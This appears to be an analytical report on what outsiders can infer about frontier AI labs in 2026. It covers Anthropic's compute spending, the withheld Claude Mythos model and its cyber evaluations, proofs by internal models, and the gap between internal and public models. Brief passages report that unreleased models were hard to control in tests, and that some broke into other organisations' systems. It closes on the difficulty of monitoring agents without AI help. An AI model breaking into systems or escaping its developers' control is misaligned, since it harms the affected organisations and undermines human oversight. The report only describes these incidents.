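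Anthropic's true margin was probably higher than PitchBook's estimate of 44%, given its computing bill. A 44% margin means direct costs of 56 cents per dollar of revenue, and all of Anthropic's computing cost only 48 cents. Even if none of that computing went to training, other direct costs, such as the cloud companies' share of marketplace sales, would have to be 8 cents for the estimate to be right. If a quarter of it went to training, they would have to be 20 cents. How much higher the margin was depends on the split between training and serving, which outsiders would have to guess.

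### From $417 billion to $900 billion

In the same week, press reports gave totals for Anthropic's future spending that differed by a factor of two. The October version of the filing left the overall total blank, so reporters and analysts added up different parts of it.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years | Forlini |
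| $542–567 billion | The same contracts, plus capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven service agreements and equipment leases | Tully |
| About $800 billion | Commitments to each partner, added together | Parekh |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, as Anthropic stated them on 2 November | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's updated total of 10 November | EconoTimes |

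Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the $417 billion as a deal that Anthropic signed with various providers on 31 December 2025. That date can't be right for the largest contracts, since according to Sean, Anthropic signed with Google in March 2026 and Amazon in April. It is more likely the date of the last annual accounts, after which the company counted new agreements separately. Forlini also reports $125.2 billion of rent over five years, excluding interest, for equipment in data centres that Anthropic will equip itself. This rent is not included in the total.

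Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arrived at roughly $800 billion, as did Parekh. The company's own total is higher than all of these figures, but Sean notes that it excludes an estimated $125–150 billion of Google chips for 2028 to 2031, which Forlini had included. Adding them would bring the company's total to more than $1 trillion.

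AllMind's estimate of "above $180 billion" was far below any of these figures, but much of the difference came from later deals rather than an error by AllMind. It counted deals that companies had announced by early September. Anthropic kept adding to its SpaceX deals until October and began to sign contracts for its own equipment around the end of September. The estimate was a sound minimum, but it was out of date within weeks.

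None of the totals shows how many chips Anthropic was using. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), only about 8% of the total, $70.7 billion, was due in the twelve months after September 2026, and almost half was due after 2030. The Microsoft agreement, for at least $44.9 billion, did not start until November 2026, and Anthropic can cancel any part that Microsoft fails to deliver.

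Some commitments are also weaker than their size suggests. Forlini reports that the SpaceX deals give Anthropic access to as much as $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. But either side could end the May 2026 agreements on 90 days' notice, so at $1.25 billion a month, the firm commitment is less than $4 billion. The quarterly expense is a better indicator of what Anthropic can run today because it covers capacity the company has already received.

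### From the bill to the data centre

Even the quarterly expense is hard to convert into a number of chips, because the price of computing varies. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss partly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. It did not give the price difference in that explanation. If the short-term capacity cost one and a half times as much, the quarter's $9.86 billion bought only as much capacity as $8.2 billion would have at the long-term price. An outsider who applied the long-term price to the whole expense would then overestimate capacity by a fifth. The conversion also depends on the type of chip, and Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

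Anthropic's spending on computing can still be used to check an estimate of its capacity. In September, Peterson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic* that the company had started the year with about 2 gigawatts. By Epoch AI's formula for power, that could run about 1.45 million H100 chips, which would supply some 3.1 billion chip-hours over the first quarter. Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion on computing that quarter, or a little over $1 per chip-hour, roughly half the $2 at which DeepSeek valued its own chip time. Anthropic may well have paid that little for Google's and Amazon's chips under long contracts. If not, Peterson's figure was too high, perhaps because it included capacity that was not yet running.

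SpaceX's filing allows a similar check on estimates based on satellite images and permits. Payments of $1.25 billion a month would rent about 860,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour, or about 570,000 at $3. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 alone had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in August 2026, and Anthropic's agreements also cover the original Colossus. The payments are compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, but also with a considerably higher or lower one. An error factor can't be calculated from the filing's passage about Anthropic because it gives a price but no chip count or megawatts.

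It did correct a different mistake, about who was using Colossus 2's computing power. SpaceX was training Grok 5 there, but it was also renting capacity at its two sites to a direct competitor. Satellite images could not have shown this, so anyone who watched Colossus 2 being built would naturally have credited its computing power to SpaceX's own Grok models.

The same problem affects longer forecasts. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He extended the growth of earlier training clusters, about tenfold every two years, and expected the largest cluster of around 2026 to have the equivalent of a million H100s and draw about a gigawatt. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 in August 2026 are 1.112 million H100 equivalents and 946 megawatts, so he was within about 11% on both measures. That is impressive for a forecast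 made two years ahead, but it compares a forecast with an outside estimate, and neither rests on a confirmed figure. Aschenbrenner was also forecasting a cluster for training, while SpaceX rents part of its capacity to someone else.

Aschenbrenner reasoned from computing power to capability, arguing that AI able to do the work of a human researcher was plausible by 2027. The size of Colossus 2 supports his argument about computing power, but his conclusion about capability needs evidence about models.

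### What exact spending leaves open

An outsider who knew Anthropic's computing bills in full would still have to estimate how much went to training and how much to serving customers. Training and experiments would account for about $2.0 billion of the third-quarter expense if their share was a fifth, and $5.9 billion if it was three-fifths. By Mertens and colleagues' equation, tripling the training compute would raise a test score of 50% to about 59%. Differences in developers' methods can matter more than that, so knowing the exact split would still leave the larger uncertainty.

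In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's computing costs rose by 77% from the quarter before, which an outsider might have taken as a sign that the company was pulling ahead. But its revenue growth slowed to 47%, after revenue had more than doubled in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz thought the slowdown reflected a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of its rivals. Users had disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra had impressed them. He also mentioned claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months, so the accounts alone can't show why growth slowed.

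Revenue partly reflects what the models can do, because customers pay for work they find useful. But it also depends on prices, marketing and the supply of chips, and it doesn't reflect models that customers can't buy, such as a better one that the company is keeping for its own researchers.

The filing's most direct evidence about capability is in its warnings to investors. Rijo reports that in the November amendment, Anthropic added that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models suggested that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Outsiders could not have calculated this from revenue, chip rentals or the size of a data centre, because it rests on measurements of Anthropic's own models and staff that they cannot repeat.

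## Frontier models held back from release in 2026

Anthropic's November warning to investors was based on internal measurements that outsiders could not repeat. Outsiders had more evidence about some individual models. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public but let selected organisations use it, and testers later checked many of the early claims about it. By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI had newer internal models, which outsiders had to judge from published proofs, incident reports and what employees told journalists.

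### The leaked draft

*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had accidentally left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. They included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model the company had finished training. In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as larger than its Opus models and "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The company planned to give the model first to organisations that defend software against attack. A spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic was testing a new model and called it "a step change".

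Some of the text used another name, Capybara, so a reader might have thought there were two models. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) explained that Anthropic had drafted the same post under two names. Whoever changed the name in the second version missed the subtitle, which still read "Claude Mythos".

Anthropic announced the model twelve days after the leak, and the announcement matched the draft. Organisations that defend software got access first, and the price was high, at $125 per million output tokens, about twice what OpenAI had charged for the original GPT-4. But the leaked text was Anthropic's own, like the revenue figures that reporters obtained before its prospectus, so its accuracy is not evidence that outsiders are good at inference. Anthropic had also written the draft for customers, which gave it a reason to exaggerate the model's abilities.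 Press accounts of the draft included no test scores, so readers could not tell how much "dramatically" meant.

### The public claims and the sceptics

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, set out why the company did not plan to offer its Mythos Preview model to the public. Instead, eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it.

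Outsiders could not check most of these findings because Anthropic withheld the details of unfixed flaws, which would help attackers. For many of them, it instead published a hash, a short code that a standard formula produces from a longer text. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from the code or write a different text that gives the same code. Once Anthropic publishes its description of a flaw, anyone can run that text through the formula and confirm that the company had already written it when the hash appeared. A matching hash does not prove that the flaw was serious or that Mythos found it without help.

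Many readers took the announcement as proof that Mythos was far better than other models at finding software flaws. Sceptics first objected that little of the evidence was public. CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) reported on 16 April that the security firm VulnCheck could credit the project with only one CVE, an entry in the public register of software flaws. The count was correct, but readers could learn little from it because the programme was nine days old and researchers normally give developers 90 days before publishing a flaw.

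A better objection came from AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding software flaws. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight smaller models the code containing a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight recognised it. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* cited this result and the security researcher Bruce Schneier's conclusion that nobody needed Mythos to find such flaws.

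The experiment supported a narrower conclusion, because AISLE's models had an easier problem than Mythos, with most of the searching already done. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security tester, points out that AISLE had shown the models only the relevant code, with hints about what to look for. Even so, just one of the eight fully identified the OpenBSD flaw. When another company, Semgrep, gave public models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities without further guidance, none found either one.

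The sceptics had a stronger case with curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos reported five problems in its code, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, called the publicity around Mythos an "amazingly successful marketing stunt". Other AI tools had already searched the code, so the low count could mean that few flaws were left. But according to a comment by Fort on the same essay, AISLE then found six more vulnerabilities in the version that curl's developers had corrected after the Mythos scan. If so, Mythos missed them. Fort was promoting a rival product, but each of the six had an entry in a public register.

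Anthropic had also tested whether Mythos could write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. *Against credulous AI hype* notes that the model fully succeeded in 72% of attempts at one type of exploit, but nearly always by using the same two flaws, which developers had since fixed. When Anthropic removed them, the rate fell to 4.4%. The 72% figure therefore mostly measured how well Mythos could use those two flaws. Readers of Anthropic's report could make this correction because Anthropic had run the second test itself.

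### Tests by outsiders

The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. The testers also had Mythos attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that they thought would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected one.

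In May the institute tested a newer version. It completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which the first version had failed, in three of ten. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that Mythos appeared to have gained new capabilities within a month of its launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a different explanation. Some testers had received an early version, while Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger one since 7 April. Early test results therefore underrated the model that Anthropic was withholding, much as AlphaGo's October games had underrated the program that Lee Sedol faced in March. (The second simulation is better evidence of the difference than the first. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do better by three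 or more out of ten about 13% of the time.)

The same confusion affected the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Sceptics argued that if GPT-5.5 matched Mythos and had been released without disaster, Anthropic must have exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI did find that GPT-5.5 was close to the early version of Mythos. Several tests were also too easy to separate the models, since both scored near the maximum. ExploitBench is a harder test that uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos gained full control in 16 to 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two.

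Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and drew a trend line through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months. The ranges overlap, but these estimates are the closest thing to a measurement of the leaked draft's "far ahead" claim, at least for writing exploits.

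Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entered in the public register was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million worth of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much computing power. XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos, found it substantially better than GPT-5.5 at spotting flaws in websites from their source code alone, but XBOW's test is private, so nobody else can repeat it.

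### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In a May update on the project, Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software, and a post on the security site Openwall (2026) preserves the figures for 22 May.

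| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

The candidates in May came from Mythos, while the November count also includes other Claude models. The numbers shrink at each step mainly because people have to check each candidate, report it and fix it. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought it suspicious that developers had fixed almost none of the flaws by June. The slow rate reflects the number of volunteers more than Mythos's capabilities. Still, the 629 fixes are the most reliable figure in the table, because each required a maintainer to accept that something was wrong.

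The unreviewed candidates deserve less trust. By May, Anthropic and outside security firms had checked 1,752 candidates that Mythos rated as serious. About 91% were real flaws, but reviewers confirmed only 1,094 as serious, so Mythos had overstated the number of serious flaws by a factor of 1.6.

VulnCheck doubted even the share of flaws that Anthropic called real. Five months into the project, VulnCheck found more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones in the public record, and counted only 202 fixes across 113 projects. Both sets of figures could be correct, because Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if someone else had already reported it, but such duplicates don't show that Mythos can find flaws that others can't.

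*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anyone could now test the model on coding or reasoning. Cybersecurity, the ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos, was the hardest for customers to measure in its successors, because Anthropic's public models include filters that block some requests. In October, Anthropic was still limiting versions with weaker filters to security professionals it had approved.

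### Hundreds of results and one famous proof

By then the companies had stronger models. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported 372 results, each of which solved an open problem or made substantial progress on one. OpenAI said that a single AI agent had produced almost all of them, each from a single prompt.

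On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with an unreleased version of Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

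The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted its wording. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code on their own computers and got the same file. Two programs confirmed that the theorem in the file matched Mathlib's exactly, which ruled out a proof of a weaker statement with a similar name. Several checking programs by different developers then verified every step from an exported copy of the proof, without running Alpöge's code, so nothing hidden in the code could have interfered.

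Outsiders could check the proof without trusting Anthropic, whereas most other evidence about internal models, such as a leaked document or a company's test score, requires some trust in whoever supplied it. The proof also shows the minimum that Alpöge and Claude could do together. By mid-November at the latest, they could prove something that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and that will remain true whatever is later discovered about how they did it.

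But the minimum applies to Alpöge and Claude together, since Lean can check a proof but not who suggested the ideas. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). OpenAI's results are better evidence of what a model can do alone, if OpenAI described the prompts accurately.

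### What a proof leaves open

The cost of a proof is hard to infer from the finished text. Alpöge said his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages. At roughly 700 tokens a page, that is 175 million tokens, which would cost about $22,000 at Mythos Preview's price. Discarded attempts could have used ten times as many tokens or ten thousand times as many. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Anthropic could produce such a proof every week or had devoted a large share of its chips to this one.

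Outsiders can't tell from a proof how often the model succeeds. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. A proof checker can discard the failures automatically, so they use up only computing time. Outsiders also can't work out the success rate from the number of published results unless they know how many problems the model tried. OpenAI's 372 results would mean a success rate of 37% if the model had tried 1,000 problems, but less than 2% if it had tried 20,000.

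Mathematics may also be one of such models' strongest subjects. Developers can train a model by rewarding answers that a program can check, as DeepSeek did with R1, and formal proofs are ideal for this. A program can't quickly check a business plan or a medical decision. OpenAI's o1 already had a clearer advantage in mathematics than in writing, so a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could still be unreliable at ordinary office work.

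A proof by an internal model shows that public models are weaker only if they fail on the same problem when given similar guidance and computing power. Semgrep ran a similar test when it gave public models the files in which Mythos had found flaws. The comparison is now harder to make in mathematics, because a public model could look up the published solution or learn it in training.

### Employees' accounts

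Outsiders have depended mainly on employees for the claim that internal models are much better in general. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and that they struggled to control in internal tests. Some thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Mills also wrote that no internal model yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

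This is much better sourcing than that of the 2023 reports about Q*, which relied on one person's description of the project's abilities. But the two dozen people's accounts are not independent, because colleagues attend the same meetings and read the same internal results. Someone can also know about a debate without having used the model. Worried employees are more likely than satisfied ones to call a journalist. "Far more powerful" could describe a model that finishes tasks twice as long or one that does a different kind of work.

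Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The published proofs show that unreleased models were very strong in at least one field. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denied having much stronger internal models. An Anthropic spokesperson said instead that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Companies have also reported incidents in which unreleased models broke into other organisations' systems, but these reports describe what the models did when something went wrong rather than how well they usually perform.

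### From weeks to months

The gap between internal and public models can mean a delay or a difference in ability. Outsiders can often find a minimum for the delay by measuring the time between the first sign of a model and its release.

| Model | First evidence that it existed | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when OpenAI finished training it | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
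| Claude Mythos | 26 March 2026, after Anthropic had finished training it | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | At least 10 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 | Not by 24 November | At least 7 weeks |
| The Claude that worked on the Riemann proof | 15 November 2026 | Not by 24 November | At least 9 days |

The date for OpenAI's model assumes that the model behind its October results also produced its September work on the Navier–Stokes equations, as OpenAI's announcement implies. Only GPT-4's delay is measured from a disclosed end of training to the release of the same model. Fable 5 was in the same class as Mythos but was a different product. The delays for the other two models were still growing when Mills described them as unreleased. The nine days for the newest Claude are counted from when outsiders first heard of it, and Anthropic may have been using it for months.

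None of the 2026 delays is yet known to be longer than GPT-4's. The difference in ability may still be larger, because models have been improving faster. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every T months, a model that is d months newer can complete tasks longer by a factor of

2^(d/T)

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the AI Security Institute estimated the doubling time for cybersecurity at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster pace. A seven-month delay gives a factor of 1.8 if the doubling time is eight months and 2.8 if it is 4.7 months. If the doubling time fell to two months, a delay of two and a half months would give a factor of 2.4, more than a seven-month delay gives at the eight-month doubling time. But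 the formula assumes steady progress, and the institute did not know whether the recent jump was the start of a new trend.

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of trend, meaning that an outsider who extended the trend in earlier models' scores would not have expected a model this good at writing exploits until about November. The seven months are not the length of time Anthropic withheld the model.

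### Whether the gap will grow

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the difference in ability to grow for the reason the formula shows, and the delays to get longer. He argues that a company can use a model for recursive self-improvement, meaning the development of better models, as soon as the model works. To sell the same model, the company needs filters against misuse, interfaces, arrangements with cloud companies, legal review and extra training for tasks such as designing slides. This work takes staff and computing power away from building the next model.

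He thinks the rewards of releasing a model will shrink at the same time. If each new release replaces more workers, it could provoke the public or the government, while research inside the company would attract less attention. The leading company might also expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models.

Commercial pressure is also a reason to expect short delays. A company that keeps its best model to itself may lose customers to a rival, and Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in a quarter when its public models compared less well with OpenAI's. Anthropic also needs revenue to pay for its computing, so Patel's argument about long-term earnings works only if investors will cover those bills in the meantime. So far the pressure seems to have been strong. In April Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but two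 months later it was selling a model of the same class.

Safety work could widen or narrow the gap between internal and released models. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, which would widen the gap if its internal research continued at the same speed. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and that kind of delay holds back internal models too. Patel argues that before a company can trust a model to build its successor, the model needs every safeguard it would need for public release. If companies accepted this, safety would be a weaker reason to keep a model internal while using it for research.

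Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel would require them to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days during the wait. Outsiders could then test each model before it helped to build the next. Some of the people Mills interviewed favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies and giving outsiders only products based on them, for fields such as science and mathematics. Outsiders would see more results like the proofs but have fewer chances to choose the tasks the models attempt.

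### Evaluators with inside access

Independent evaluators can reveal some of what a model can do when a company lets them test it but withholds it from the public. The AI Security Institute chose its own tasks for Mythos, tested earlier models on the same tasks, and published Mythos's failures as well as its successes. Anthropic's customers could learn more from these results than from the company's announcement.

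Such tests can still underestimate a model. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack, and larger allowances were still helping the model make more progress at that limit. A company also decides which version to hand over. According to a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the early version produced both the institute's first results and those of METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Readers unaware that a stronger version existed would have taken those scores to reflect Mythos's full capabilities. Companies have also sought control over what evaluators publish, which could prevent an evaluator from mentioning a stronger model.

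METR has also begun to investigate what internal models have done, which scores on prepared tests can't show. In August 2026 it published an analysis of one of that year's incidents. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, one researcher concluded from the analysis that AI agents generate too much activity for people to realistically monitor without help from more AI. Even an evaluator with full access to a company's records would therefore have to rely on other models to decide which records a person should read.
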